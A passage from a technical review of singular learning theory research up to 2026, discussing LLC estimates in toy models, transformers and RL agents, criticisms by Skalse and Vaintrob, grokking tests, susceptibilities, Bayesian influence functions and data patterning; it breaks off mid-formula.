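The Anthropic researchers who introduced the toy model of superposition in 2022 had noticed that its loss often stays level for a while and then drops suddenly, as the arrangement of the arrows that represent the inputs changes. Chen and colleagues asked whether these drops during training correspond to phase transitions of the posterior, such as the one from pentagon to hexagon that they had found at around 600 observations. They knew the exact λ for several solutions, so they did not rely entirely on the estimator.

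In one set of runs, they trained the network on 1,000 examples, starting close to a square arrangement so that it would pass through solutions with a high loss. In another, they started 400 runs from samples of the posterior at n = 100. The loss levelled off at the values they had calculated for squares, pentagons and their variants. Each time the loss dropped, the estimated LLC rose. For the most degenerate solutions, the estimates were negative but still in the right order.

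They proposed that every jump during training has a Bayesian antecedent, a sample size at which the same two regions swap order in posterior probability. Their calculations supported this for all the jumps they observed except possibly two. The condition is weak, because neither region has to be the most probable. One observed jump goes from the pentagon to a variant in which the network gives the unused sixth output a small positive constant. The variant has a λ of 8.5 and a loss of 0.0618, compared with 7 and 0.0687 for the pentagon. Based on the leading terms of the free energy, the two swap order near n = 1,590. By then the hexagon, which has the same λ as the variant and a lower loss, is far more probable than both.

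Chen and colleagues never saw training go from the pentagon to the hexagon, although this is the posterior's clearest transition. They suggest that regions may be too far apart in parameter space, or separated by too high a barrier, for SGD to cross. So although the same solutions appear in both SGD training and the posterior, and λ tends to rise in both, the experiment doesn't show that SGD follows the posterior's path.

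### Stages in small transformers

*The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) applied the estimator to transformers, the architecture of current language models. Researchers already knew that in-context learning, the use of earlier text to improve predictions, gets abruptly better when induction heads form. The paper tested whether researchers could use the LLC to divide training into stages without deciding in advance what to look for.

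The language model had about 3 million parameters and two layers, each with eight attention heads. An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout 50,000 training steps, smoothed the curve and placed a boundary wherever it levelled off, dividing training into five stages. They compared these stages with separate measurements of what the model could do and how its heads behaved.

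| Training steps | Main change in the model | Estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Learns which word fragment tends to follow which | rises |
| 900 to 6,500 | Learns common longer sequences | rises |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | First-layer heads begin to attend to the previous position | falls slightly |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form in the second layer | rises |
| 17,000 to 50,000 | No comparably clear new structure | rises slightly |

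The loss falls in every stage, so a falling loss alone does not mark the boundaries. An induction head needs a head in the layer below it that records which word came before, and the LLC separated the formation of these two parts into the two middle stages.

The second transformer learned linear regression from examples. Each input was a series of up to eight points on a new random linear function of four variables, and the model had to predict the next value. It first learned to ignore the examples and predict zero, the average answer, and then learned to use them. In the next two stages, the loss hardly changed but the estimated LLC fell considerably. Other measurements showed that during these stages the model was getting worse on unusual inputs and many weights in its normalisation layers were shrinking to zero.

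These falls do not fit the simplest reading of Watanabe's theory, in which phase transitions always go towards a higher λ. When training moves late to a region with both a lower loss and a lower λ, the reason must lie in how SGD moves. A small fall, like the one in the third stage of the language model, may also be a sampler error. The study therefore supports the LLC as an indicator of structural change more than it supports treating each stage as a Bayesian phase transition. The paper's title changed to *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* when a journal published it in 2025, but the experiments show that degeneracy and development change together, which is weaker evidence than "drives" suggests.

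The absolute values of these estimates mean little in language models. Lau and colleagues trained a model of the same design ten times and got very similar estimates, all a small fraction of the parameter count. But they set β to 1/log 100, using the training batch size of 100 rather than the roughly five million text sequences in each run. A different β could have given different but equally stable estimates.

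### Single attention heads

A rise in the LLC of a whole network does not show where the network has changed. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) measured the LLC of a single attention head by letting the sampler move only that head's weights and keeping all the others fixed. They could also replace the training data in the loss with another kind of text, such as computer code, to see how much of a head's structure served that kind of text.

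The values for separate parts do not add up to the value for the whole. In the one-neuron model with a true function of zero, fixing b at 0 makes every a equally good, so the refined coefficient of a is 0 at the crossing point. The refined coefficient of b is also 0 there, but the LLC of the pair is 1/2. In the ReLU example with excess loss ½(ab − 1)², each weight has a refined coefficient of 1/2, and the LLC of the pair is also 1/2. A refined LLC therefore measures how precisely one part has to be set when everything else is held at its current values.

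Wang, Hoogland and colleagues tracked the learning coefficient of each of the two-layer language model's 16 heads through training. Heads with similar functions had similar curves. The curves distinguished the heads that attend to the previous position, one that attends to the current position, the induction heads, and a larger remaining group that had memorised "multigrams", combinations of word fragments that tend to occur together but not always side by side. Measuring the loss on code made the induction heads stand out more clearly, which makes sense because code often repeats the same names.

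Earlier research had described previous-position heads and induction heads, so finding them again tested the method. The researchers also found a circuit that nobody had described before, in which multigram heads in both layers work together on more complicated patterns, such as matching pairs of brackets. They used the refined LLC to decide where to look, then used standard interpretability methods, such as switching heads off, to establish what the circuit does. The discovery shows that the measurement can be useful for exploration. However, it came from one small model without the multilayer perceptrons that make up much of a normal transformer. Hitchcock and Hoogland also found unstable SGLD curves in a four-layer model, which is a reason to repeat the measurement with a better sampler.

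### Agents that learn from rewards

Watanabe's theory concerns models that predict data, while an agent in reinforcement learning chooses actions and receives rewards. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the free energy formula to reinforcement learning, with the regret G(w) in place of the loss. The regret is the difference between the best achievable average reward and the average reward of the policy with parameters w.

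The derivation starts from the principle that probability is proportional to exp(−cost), which gives a posterior proportional to exp(−nβGₙ(w)) times the prior. It is difficult to estimate the regret of one policy w from episodes that other policies produced. Gₙ(w) does this by averaging the regret of all the episodes, with each episode i weighted by its probability under w divided by its probability under wᵢ, the policy that generated it. The expected value of Gₙ(w) is G(w). The unknown behaviour of the environment contributes equally to both probabilities and cancels, so only the probabilities of the agent's own actions remain.

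Elliott and colleagues prove that the free energy of a region then has the usual form, with the LLC of the regret as the coefficient of log n. A simple policy with high regret can therefore have the most posterior probability at first, and a more complex policy with lower regret can replace it as episodes accumulate. The theorem assumes that the model contains an optimal policy and that the episodes are independent. In real training, each policy depends on earlier episodes, so independence does not hold exactly. The regret estimate can also be very noisy. For example, if w makes each of 50 chosen actions 10% more likely than wᵢ did, that episode gets a weight of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117.

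They tested the prediction on an agent that searches for cheese in a small grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and at a uniformly random position in the rest. The agent first moved up or left with equal probability, regardless of where the cheese was. It then took a fixed route towards the top-left region that passed through the cheese when possible. Finally, it learned to go straight to the cheese. At each change, regret fell quickly and the estimated LLC rose quickly, as in the toy model of superposition.

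Earlier maze experiments had shown that agents can learn to head for the place where the reward usually is instead of the reward itself. Elliott and colleagues add a theorem that gives a reason to expect this from an ideal Bayesian learner, and a measurement that rises when the agent stops heading for the usual place. The theorem does not cover the gradient training that produced their agent, and the evidence that such training behaves similarly comes from their simple environment.

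## The dispute over what the theory explains about neural networks, 2023 to 2026

Joar Skalse, an alignment researcher, attended the Berkeley summit but left unconvinced that singular learning theory explains why neural networks predict well on new data. He gave his reasons in November 2023 in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. Murfet, Carroll and others replied in the comments and conceded some of his points.

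### Whether a low λ means good generalisation

Skalse asks why a network with 500,000 weights predicts well after training on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, even though a polynomial with the same number of coefficients, fitted to the same number of points, should by default predict badly.

For a Bayesian learner, he argues, the difference can only come from the prior and the map from parameters to functions. Watanabe's theorem assumes very little about either, so it also covers learners that generalise badly. It shows that the posterior favours solutions with low λ, but not that those solutions are simple functions or suit real data.

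His counterexample is a model with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴.

Suppose the only observation is y = 1 at x = 1. Both the constant function 1 and x⁴ fit it. Skalse claimed that x⁴ has the lowest λ of the natural candidates, and that the posterior would therefore concentrate on the most complicated one.

The claim about λ appears to be wrong. If the inputs vary, the excess loss behaves like the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients. The coefficients share no parameters, so their contributions to λ add up. Each contributes 1/2 whether or not its true value is zero, so every candidate has λ = 5/2. The candidates differ only in multiplicity, which is 11 for the constant function and 7 for x⁴, and this slightly favours the constant.

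A one-parameter model illustrates Skalse's point without this difficulty. Let f(x) = (1 − w³)x², with inputs for which x⁴ averages 1. At w = 0 the function is x², and the squared error grows like w⁶, so λ = 1/6. At w = 1 the function is zero, and the squared error grows like 9(w − 1)², so λ = 1/2. Under a uniform prior, functions within 0.001 of x² have about 300 times the probability of functions within 0.001 of zero. One can build a model that gives low λ to any chosen function.

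Murfet was not sure which function had the lower λ in the original example, but he granted the general point. In the comments on Skalse's post, he separated two questions. He thought the theory came close to explaining how a model with very many parameters can generalise at all, when BIC suggests that it should not. But he agreed that the existing results were far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data.

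Skalse still saw some progress on the second question. The average error of a parameter drawn from the posterior exceeds the lowest possible loss by about (λ + ν)/n, where ν is the singular fluctuation. This reduces the question to why λ and ν are small for networks trained on natural data. Skalse accepted that the reduction is not trivial, but he expected more from studying the map from parameters to functions directly.

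Part of the dispute concerned how enthusiasts had presented the theory. Carroll defended the title of one post, *Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*, saying that almost nobody knew of the theory at the time and that the text itself claimed only a capacity to generalise. Murfet called this part of the criticism fair, because he had met people at Berkeley and elsewhere who believed the theory had settled the second question. Foré suggested in *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* that such posts begin with a table of what deep learning researchers want and what the theory currently provides.

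Carroll considered the polynomial example pathological and expected λ to track simplicity in real networks. Skalse agreed that it almost certainly does, but replied that this assumption itself needs explaining. Another commenter offered a partial explanation. If a network with three hidden neurons generated the data and the model has four, the spare neuron creates extra freedom near the best parameters, which lowers λ. Data from a smaller network are therefore easier to learn. This follows from Watanabe's bounds for redundant neurons, but it explains learning on real data only if small networks describe the world well.

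Skalse's own explanation is that the map from parameters to functions strongly favours simple functions. He measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity K(f), the length of the shortest program that computes f, and estimates that randomly chosen weights give the function f with probability about 2^(−K(f)).

A commenter objected that theory supports only the upper bound in this estimate. If f takes up a fraction P of the parameter space, one can specify f by describing the map from parameters to functions and then using about log₂(1/P) bits to locate f's region. The shortest program for f, whose length is K(f), is at most about that long, so P is at most a constant times 2^(−K(f)). This limits the share of complicated functions but does not guarantee simple functions a large share. The bound also holds for polynomials, so it cannot explain why networks differ from them. Skalse's account therefore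 has the same gap that he found in singular learning theory.

Skalse was right that Watanabe's theorem does not explain generalisation in neural networks, but Watanabe did not claim that it did, as Carroll pointed out and Skalse accepted. Experiments are needed to find out whether low λ goes with good generalisation in trained networks.

### SGD and the posterior

Many critics object that the theorem describes Bayesian learning, while developers train networks by SGD. Skalse does not share this objection, because he thinks SGD is close enough to randomly sampling parameters that fit the data. Murfet thought the gap was probably wider than Skalse believed.

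Theory partly links SGD to Bayesian sampling. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) cites 2017 work by Stephan Mandt and others showing that SGD with a constant step size often behaves like a sampler from a tempered posterior. Near a minimum, the random choice of minibatches pushes the weights around while the gradient pulls them back, and the balance between the two produces a distribution of weights around the minimum.

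The resemblance has limits even there. If the model is y = wx and the data follow y = x exactly, every example has a gradient of zero at w = 1, so SGD stops moving there. But the posterior, assuming a noise variance of 1, still has a width of order 1/√n. Something similar happens when a large network fits every training example.

A local resemblance also does not determine which of several distant regions SGD will reach, and free energy is used to compare such regions. An exact sampler visits regions in the right proportions only if it runs long enough to cross between them. In the toy model of superposition, Chen and colleagues never saw SGD make the posterior's clearest transition, from the pentagon to the hexagon.

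Grokking provides a sharper test. A network groks when it fits its training data but predicts badly on new data, then abruptly starts to predict well after much more training. Researchers usually study it in modular addition, where the network learns to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by a prime p. The network can memorise the sums in its training set or learn the general rule.

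Dmitry Vaintrob, who had measured λ in such networks with Nina Panickssery, argued in the same discussion that explaining why they sometimes memorise requires treating SGD and Bayesian sampling as very different. Another commenter replied that the memorising solution also has some posterior probability, so a sampler should find it now and then. But that probability can be tiny. If two solutions fit equally well and their λ differs by 10, the leading term gives odds of n¹⁰ to 1, or 10³⁰ to 1 for a thousand examples, so a sampler at equilibrium would in practice never be seen at the less likely solution.

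This objection is quite strong, because the theorem does not predict which solution SGD reaches or when. Only the looser connection that Chen and colleagues found in the toy model remains.

### Finite data and nearly singular losses

Vaintrob raises a different problem in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. He accepts the Bayesian description of learning and Watanabe's theorem, but doubts that real networks ever have enough data for the theorem to apply to them.

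The free energy formula omits a term that stays bounded as n grows but can be very large when there are many parameters. Suppose two solutions have the same loss, but the first has a λ lower by 10 and the loss around it curves twice as sharply in 1,000 directions. The sharper curvature adds ½ · 1,000 · log 2, or about 347, to its free energy. The lower λ subtracts 10 log n, which is only about 108 for 50,000 examples. The first solution gets more posterior weight only when n exceeds 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Vaintrob says that in the worst case, the data needed grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters.

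The theorem also requires an exact singularity, and a tiny change to the loss can remove one. If the excess loss is u⁴, then λ = 1/4. If it is u⁴ + 0.01u², then λ = 1/2, because the second term dominates close enough to zero. But the exponent that describes how fast the low-loss region shrinks depends on the tolerance. It is about 0.29 at a tolerance of 1/1,000 and reaches 0.50 only near 1/1,000,000. A statistician with a thousand observations would therefore see an exponent close to 1/4, although the theorem gives 1/2.

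Real networks only approximate their targets, so Vaintrob expects most apparent singularities in their losses to be of this kind. Exact symmetries, such as the rescaling of ReLU neurons, remain but account for only a small part of the degeneracy that researchers measure.

An experiment in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) illustrates the problem. The models were ordinary polynomials of degree 1 to 1,000, each fitted to 500 points. A polynomial is a regular model, so λ should be half the number of coefficients. The estimates were lower than this for all three input ranges, and lowest for the narrowest, from −0.5 to 0.5. Two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval, so the model stays regular on a limited range. This rules out Lakkapragada's suggested explanation for the low estimates, that different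 coefficients can give the same function on such a range.

A better explanation is that the loss is nearly flat in many directions. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, x²⁰ is below one in a million, so 500 observations contain almost no information about its coefficient. For degrees of 500 and above, there are also more coefficients than observations. The estimator therefore measures how many directions matter at that sample size, which is different from the exact λ but may be more useful.

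Vaintrob gives two examples where he thinks the theory fails even for Bayesian learning. The first is modular addition with squared error. Physicists' mean-field theory, which treats the neurons as independent draws from a common distribution, predicts the free energy of a wide network, and experiments confirm the prediction. The network averages over many neurons to get approximately correct answers. To leading order, each neuron adds a fixed amount to the free energy, given by an integral over the distribution rather than a rational number determined by a singularity.

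The second example is a matrix written as a product of two smaller ones, as in reduced-rank regression. Watanabe's theory gives a low λ if some of the matrix's singular values, which measure the strength of its independent components, are exactly zero. The formula becomes accurate when n is much larger than 1/s², where s is the smallest nonzero singular value. In weight matrices from real networks, the i-th largest singular value is roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α between 0.3 and 0.5, so no gap separates the large values from the small ones.

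With α = 0.4 and a largest value of 1, about 316 components exceed 1/√n at n = 100, and about 750 do at n = 200. More components become detectable with more data, so no fixed λ describes the whole process. Vaintrob compared the theory's formula with the exact Bayesian answer and reports that the formula gets even the rate of growth wrong, though he leaves out much of the calculation.

Murfet had earlier told Skalse, in answer to doubts about large n, that only experiments can settle when such a formula is accurate. He cited the toy model of superposition, where the formula worked at a few hundred observations, and said it was an open question whether the formula would help with large language models. The toy model has 18 parameters, so it does not test Vaintrob's point about high dimensions. Lau and colleagues' estimates were accurate for linear networks with 100 million parameters, but those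 networks had exactly singular targets.

Skalse had also objected to the limit of infinite data, because classical theory already guarantees good generalisation there for any model with a finite VC dimension. It does, but Watanabe's result also gives the rate at which the error falls, which depends on the true function. Skalse had a further doubt about ReLU networks, whose loss has kinks. An analytic loss is flatter where valleys of low loss cross, which is the only reason the posterior concentrates there. If the loss is instead the smaller of |a| and |b|, the two valleys keep the same width up to the crossing, and the posterior does not concentrate there.

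Vaintrob proposes to describe the measurements researchers make with the theory's tools in the language of physics, rather than reject them. The LLC estimator is nβ times the average rise in loss. This corresponds to a heat capacity, the energy a system holds per unit of temperature, which is meaningful whether or not a singularity produces it. In classical physics, each direction with a quadratic energy contributes 1/2 to the heat capacity, just as each quadratic direction of the loss contributes 1/2 to λ.

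This objection is the most serious because it applies even if SGD behaves exactly like a Bayesian sampler. It weakens the claim that singularities explain a measured LLC, but the LLC can still indicate that a network has changed. Both of Vaintrob's examples come from simple models, so it is unknown how often real networks fall outside the range where the theorem applies.

### What counts as a phase transition

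Many deep learning papers call any sudden drop in the loss or S-shaped rise in accuracy a phase transition, whether or not it corresponds to a jump of the posterior. The distinction matters because developmental interpretability is based on the conjecture that most abrupt changes in training do correspond to such jumps.

A network with two weights shows how a sudden drop can have a different cause. Suppose it computes abx, the target is x, and the inputs have average square 1. The excess loss is ½(ab − 1)². If gradient descent starts at a = b = 0.01, each weight can grow only as fast as the other allows, and the product u = ab follows the equation

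du/dt = 2u(1 − u).

The product takes 2.3 units of time to rise from 0.0001 to 0.01, and the loss hardly changes during that time. By 6.9 units the product has reached 0.99 and the loss is almost zero. Starting each factor at 0.001 instead of 0.01 doubles the length of the plateau.

The posterior has no counterpart to this delay. With noise of variance 1, about 30 observations make weights near zero roughly e¹⁵ times less likely than the solution, regardless of where training starts. The S-shaped curve arises because two components have to grow together.

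Chen and colleagues' idea of a Bayesian antecedent can be used to check individual cases. A change that lowers the loss passes if it also raises λ and fails if it lowers λ. The check is easy to pass, but some stages of transformer training clearly fail it, because the estimated LLC fell during them.

The objection is therefore right about much of the usage, and an abrupt curve alone is not evidence for Watanabe's theory. But the conjecture could still hold for particular changes, and researchers can examine each change by measuring the loss and the LLC before and after it.

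### Tests on grokking

Lakkapragada tried to predict how long a network takes to grok. The hypothesis comes from Arrhenius's law in chemistry, under which the waiting time for a reaction grows exponentially with the energy barrier. If a network has memorised at step i and grokked by step j, the formula is

j − i ∝ exp(β(Fᵢ − Fⱼ)),

where Fᵢ and Fⱼ are the free energies at the two steps and β is a constant that depends on the training settings.

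The task was addition modulo 53, with 40% of the 2,809 possible pairs used for training. Of 500 networks, 168 grokked. Lakkapragada estimated the LLC of each of these before and after grokking, and compared the change in free energy with the logarithm of the waiting time. The fitted line sloped downwards and explained little of the variation. Lakkapragada counts this as support, but the formula as written requires an upward slope if β is positive.

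The test has other weaknesses. It left out the 332 networks that had not grokked, which probably removed many of the longest waits. It also measured only the difference between the two states, while Arrhenius's law concerns the height of the barrier between them. Lakkapragada leaves estimating the barrier to future work.

A second experiment applied the formula to 60 training runs of the toy model of superposition. It counted a transition wherever a stretch of the smoothed loss curve accounted for at least 10% of the total fall in loss. This time the fitted line sloped upwards, but it sloped downwards when a cruder method was used to detect transitions. Lakkapragada called the result inconclusive.

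Lakkapragada had more success predicting how the LLC depends on the size of a problem. For products of two matrices with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and rank r, theory gives λ = 100r − 0.5r². The fitted curve had the terms 87.3r − 0.43r², about 13% below the prediction. For autoencoders, which squeeze their input through a narrow layer and reconstruct it, the LLC rose almost perfectly in line with the dimension of the data. Lakkapragada knew of no precedent for this pattern.

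Lakkapragada mentions in passing a result that bears on Skalse's objection. In a task with sine waves, a wide ReLU network meant to memorise had a lower estimated LLC than a linear model built from sine and cosine functions, which was meant to generalise. Lakkapragada did not publish the numbers, but if the estimates are right, a lower LLC does not indicate better generalisation when the two models have different architectures.

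Cullen and colleagues use λ to determine which of two solutions with near-zero training loss has the higher posterior probability, and attribute the timing of the switch between them to the dynamics of SGD. The Arrhenius hypothesis links these two questions. In their account, a network groks when it moves from a memorising solution with a higher LLC to a generalising one with a lower LLC. Since both fit the training data, Watanabe's formula gives the generalising solution the higher posterior probability at every sample size for which it is accurate. The delay would therefore come from SGD rather than from a phase transition of the posterior.

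They derived formulas for λ in a network with K hidden neurons, each of which squares a weighted sum of its inputs. For addition modulo p, a neuron has 2p input weights and p output weights, and one rescaling of these weights leaves its contribution unchanged. That leaves 3p − 1 directions per neuron, and a typical generalising solution has λ equal to half the total, ½K(3p − 1). For memorisation, they assumed that the hidden weights stay at their random starting values and only the output weights are trained, which gives a λ between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK.

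These formulas give the generalising solution a higher λ than the memorising one, the opposite of what the account requires. In the main experiment, where p is 53 and K is 1,024, the memorising λ is between 2,783 and 27,136, while the generalising λ is 80,896. The comparison is imperfect because the memorising calculation ignores the hidden weights. Cullen and colleagues also note that a trained network may use fewer distinct neurons than it has, which would lower its λ. The generalising λ would fall below the upper memorising figure only if the network used at most 343 distinct neurons out of 1,024, and below the lower figure only if it used at most 35. But the measured LLC of the trained networks grew in proportion to their width, so Cullen and colleagues infer that a wide network is not just a small solution with spare neurons.

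The measurements fit the account better than the formulas do. Across 100 training runs with different random seeds, the estimated LLC peaked and then fell as accuracy on new sums improved, while training accuracy hardly changed. The estimates closely followed the loss on new data, although they used only training data. The trace of the Hessian, a standard measure of total curvature, also peaked before the network generalised. It then rose again while the LLC continued to fall, so the late decline in the LLC was not simply a general loss of curvature.

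Within one architecture and one task, generalisation therefore improved as the LLC fell. The experiment does not establish that SGD moves to the new region because that region has more posterior mass. Training also included weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights and can favour the generalising solution by itself.

### How far a network can be compressed

Another test of what the LLC measures is whether networks with a lower LLC tolerate coarser rounding of their weights, as the theory suggests they should. Suppose someone rounds a single weight u to save memory. If the loss rises like u², the LLC (λ) is 1/2, and cutting the allowed increase in loss by a factor of 16 requires two more bits. If the loss rises like u⁴, λ is 1/4, and the same cut requires one more bit.

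In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) compressed language models from the Pythia family by several methods, including storing weights at lower precision and replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones. The estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) correlated closely with how far they could compress a model, and for some methods the relationship was linear.

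This is evidence that the estimates carry information about real language models, where no exact λ is available for comparison. The evidence holds whether or not the low values come from exact singularities, because weights can also be rounded along directions in which the loss is only nearly flat. Skalse's question about generalisation remains open, since a network can be easy to compress and still predict badly on new data.

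## Reading and shaping networks through their training data, 2025 and 2026

A local learning coefficient (LLC) is a single number that describes a network or one part of it. It does not show which patterns in the data the network has learned. Starting in 2025, researchers at Timaeus also measured how each part of a network responds when the training data change slightly. For a network with 16 attention heads and a dozen kinds of text, this gives nearly 200 numbers.

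### From one number to many responses

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, call these responses susceptibilities. The term comes from physics, where a material's magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly its magnetisation responds to a weak magnetic field. Here a change in the data corresponds to the field.

Replacing a small fraction h of the training data with computer code changes the loss and the local posterior around the trained weights. For a part C of the network, let φ(w) be the rise in the original loss when only C's weights move. The susceptibility of C to code is the rate at which the posterior average of φ changes as h increases from zero, divided by nβ.

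Measuring it does not require a second posterior. Let ΔL(w) be the loss on code minus the loss on the ordinary training data. Raising h multiplies the posterior density by exp(−nβhΔL), which takes weight away from parameters that do badly on code. Differentiating the average of φ then gives

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL),

where the covariance is over the original local posterior. The same samples therefore give the response to any number of kinds of text, although each part of the network needs its own run of the sampler.

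As an example, suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and its training data are half code and half prose. Its excess loss is u² on code and v² on prose, so its loss on the mixture is ½u² + ½v². With nβ = 8 and a restoring force of γ = 2, u and v are independent Gaussian variables in the local posterior, each with variance 1/10. For the part u and a shift towards code, φ = ½u² and ΔL = ½u² − ½v². The variance of u² is 0.02, so χ = −¼ · 0.02 = −0.005. The other three values can be calculated in the same way.

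| Part | Shift towards code | Shift towards prose |
|---|---|---|
| u | −0.005 | +0.005 |
| v | +0.005 | −0.005 |

More code makes the loss steeper in u, so u varies less. With h = 0.1, code makes up 55% of the data, and the susceptibility predicts that the average of φ for u will fall by 8 · 0.005 · 0.1 = 0.0040. The exact fall is 0.0037, from 0.0500 to 0.0463.

Baker and colleagues' description of a susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the LLC is only loosely true. They describe it this way because nβ times the average of φ is the LLC estimate for that part. But the susceptibility is still calculated from the loss on the old data, whereas the LLC on the new mixture uses the new loss. In the example, the average of φ for u falls, but the LLC estimate for u on the new mixture rises slightly, from 0.400 to 0.407.

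The change to the data can also be a single token (a word or word fragment) in its context. A negative susceptibility then means that changes to C that make the token less likely also tend to raise the overall loss, as one would expect if C helps to predict such tokens. Baker and colleagues say that C "expresses" the token in this case and "suppresses" it if the susceptibility is positive. These names are interpretations of a correlation, and the researchers found no simple relation between susceptibilities and each head's direct effect on the model's output scores.

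### Recovering known circuits in a small language model

They tested the method on the two-layer language model with 3 million parameters whose heads Timaeus had already sorted by their refined LLC curves. They varied the data by mixing in 10% of text from one source at a time, such as legal opinions, patents, mathematics problems or company emails. They also computed susceptibilities for 20,000 single tokens from each source and put them in a table with one row per token and one column per head. In each layer, principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of columns that vary most, gave three components that they could interpret.

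| Component | Share of variance, first layer | Share of variance, second layer | Contrast between tokens | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3% | 99.1% | Word endings against word starts and spaces | All heads alike |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.4% | Word endings against repeated pairs | Induction circuit against all other heads |
| 3 | 0.7% | 0.1% | Closing brackets against other tokens | Several heads that match brackets, with others |

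The second component is the most convincing. A repeated pair is two tokens that occurred together earlier in the text, where the second does not commonly follow the first. Induction heads predict these patterns. The component divides the heads in each layer into two groups, one of which contains exactly the heads that earlier experiments had assigned to the induction circuit. A random division of eight heads into two groups would match a given division about once in 128 tries. The component also picked out the induction circuit in three more models trained from different random starting points, where different heads formed the circuit.

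The match is weaker for brackets. Of the five heads that stand out in the third component, earlier experiments had linked three to pairing brackets.

The first component accounts for almost all the variance, and Baker and colleagues take it as a sign that the model has learned to divide text into words. Part of this component may come from the estimator. For each head, the estimator averages the product of φ and ΔL while only that head's weights move, but it averages ΔL alone while all the weights move. This adds a term that depends on the token but has nearly the same pattern for every head. Such a term would produce a component in which all heads agree, but it would not produce the second component.

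Other checks suggest that the susceptibilities are not noise. The components hardly changed when the researchers drew new samples of tokens. The values also depend on context. For example, in scientific papers, one head has a positive susceptibility to "to" in ordinary English sentences and a negative one when "to" is part of the typesetting command for an arrow. Susceptibilities have almost no correlation with the effect of switching a head off, the standard test of what a head does, so they measure something different.

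The sampler remains the main weakness, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge. They used γ = 300 and nβ = 30. With these settings and a quadratic loss, any direction with curvature below 10 contributes less than half of what it should to the average of φ, so the results mainly reflect the directions of highest curvature around the trained weights. Little is known about how the susceptibilities depend on these settings.

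### Watching structure form

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) mapped the same model in *Embryology of a Language Model* to look for structure that earlier work had missed. Each token in context has 16 susceptibilities, one for each head. The UMAP algorithm places tokens with similar susceptibilities near one another on a plane. Biologists make similar maps of cells from gene activity to follow how an embryo develops.

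The researchers made maps at four points in training. After 900 steps, the map was a thin streak in which most kinds of tokens were mixed, and a single component explained 98.8% of the variance. By the end of training, this share had fallen to 95.2%, and the map had distinct bands for word endings, word starts, numbers and brackets. The map grew thicker as the induction circuit formed, because repeated pairs moved away from other tokens. Models trained from three other random starting points produced similar maps.

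The new finding was a group of spaces and line breaks that separated from the main body of the map. Wang and colleagues named it the "spacing fin". Its tokens follow long runs of other spaces, and the researchers concluded that the model had developed a structure for counting spaces. The model's small vocabulary leaves many spaces as separate tokens, which probably makes this structure more important. UMAP can distort the overall shape of the data, so the researchers relied on which tokens lie close together and checked this against the original susceptibilities.

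Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tested the finding by retraining the model on altered text. When they shortened every run of spaces to a single space, the fin lost its shape and its tokens spread towards one end of the map. When they expanded half of the closing curly brackets into runs of up to 50, a new fin of brackets appeared, ordered by the number of brackets that came before. The fins therefore depend on long runs in the training data. This supports the idea that the model tracks the length of a run, but does not show how it does so.

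In *Towards Spectroscopy* (January 2026), Andrew Gordon and others looked for clusters in the susceptibilities of Pythia-14M, a public language model with 14 million parameters. According to Wang and Murfet, half of these clusters match features that sparse autoencoders find in the larger Pythia-70M. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Two very different methods therefore give partly matching results about what these models have learned. The clusters without a match could be structure the autoencoders missed, differences between the two models, or noise.

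### Tracing a prediction to a training example

The same covariance can show which training examples affect a prediction. Let φ be the loss on a test example, and let the change in the data be extra weight on one training example. The response is then

−Cov(loss on the training example, loss on the test example).

If the losses on a training example and a test example tend to rise and fall together across the posterior, giving the training example more weight lowers the loss on the test example. The Bayesian influence function measures this effect. Statisticians had studied it before Philipp Kreer, Wilson Wu and others adapted it to the local posterior of a single trained network in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025).

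Classical influence functions, which date from the 1970s, estimate the same effect from gradients. The estimated effect is proportional to −g₁ᵀH⁻¹g₂, where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the two losses at the trained weights and H is the Hessian of the training loss. H has no inverse in a singular model and is impractical to compute in a large network, so users approximate it.

If the loss is quadratic, the local posterior is Gaussian with covariance (nβH + γI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. Replacing each example's loss with its linear approximation then turns the Bayesian formula into −g₁ᵀ(nβH + γI)⁻¹g₂, which is the classical formula with the usual remedy for zero eigenvalues, a small constant added to every eigenvalue. The Bayesian version can do better where the loss is not quadratic, because the sampler uses the actual loss.

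*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* reports that the new estimator matches the accuracy of the best classical methods, scales better with model size and works for networks with billions of parameters. The estimator saves the most computation when tracing a few specific predictions, because classical methods must first compute a demanding approximation of the Hessian, though they can reuse it for many later predictions. The Bayesian method instead needs the loss on every example of interest at every sampled set of weights, so the computation it requires grows with the number of examples.

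### Choosing data to produce a structure

If susceptibilities predict how a network responds to a change in its data, researchers can also ask which change would produce a response they want. Wang and Murfet call this patterning. Let dh be a list of small changes in the weights of different kinds of data, and dμ the resulting changes in the averages of φ for the different parts. Leaving out the factor nβ, dμ = χ dh, where χ is the table of susceptibilities. The smallest change in the data that produces a desired dμ, or comes as close to it as possible, is

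dh = χ⁺ dμ,

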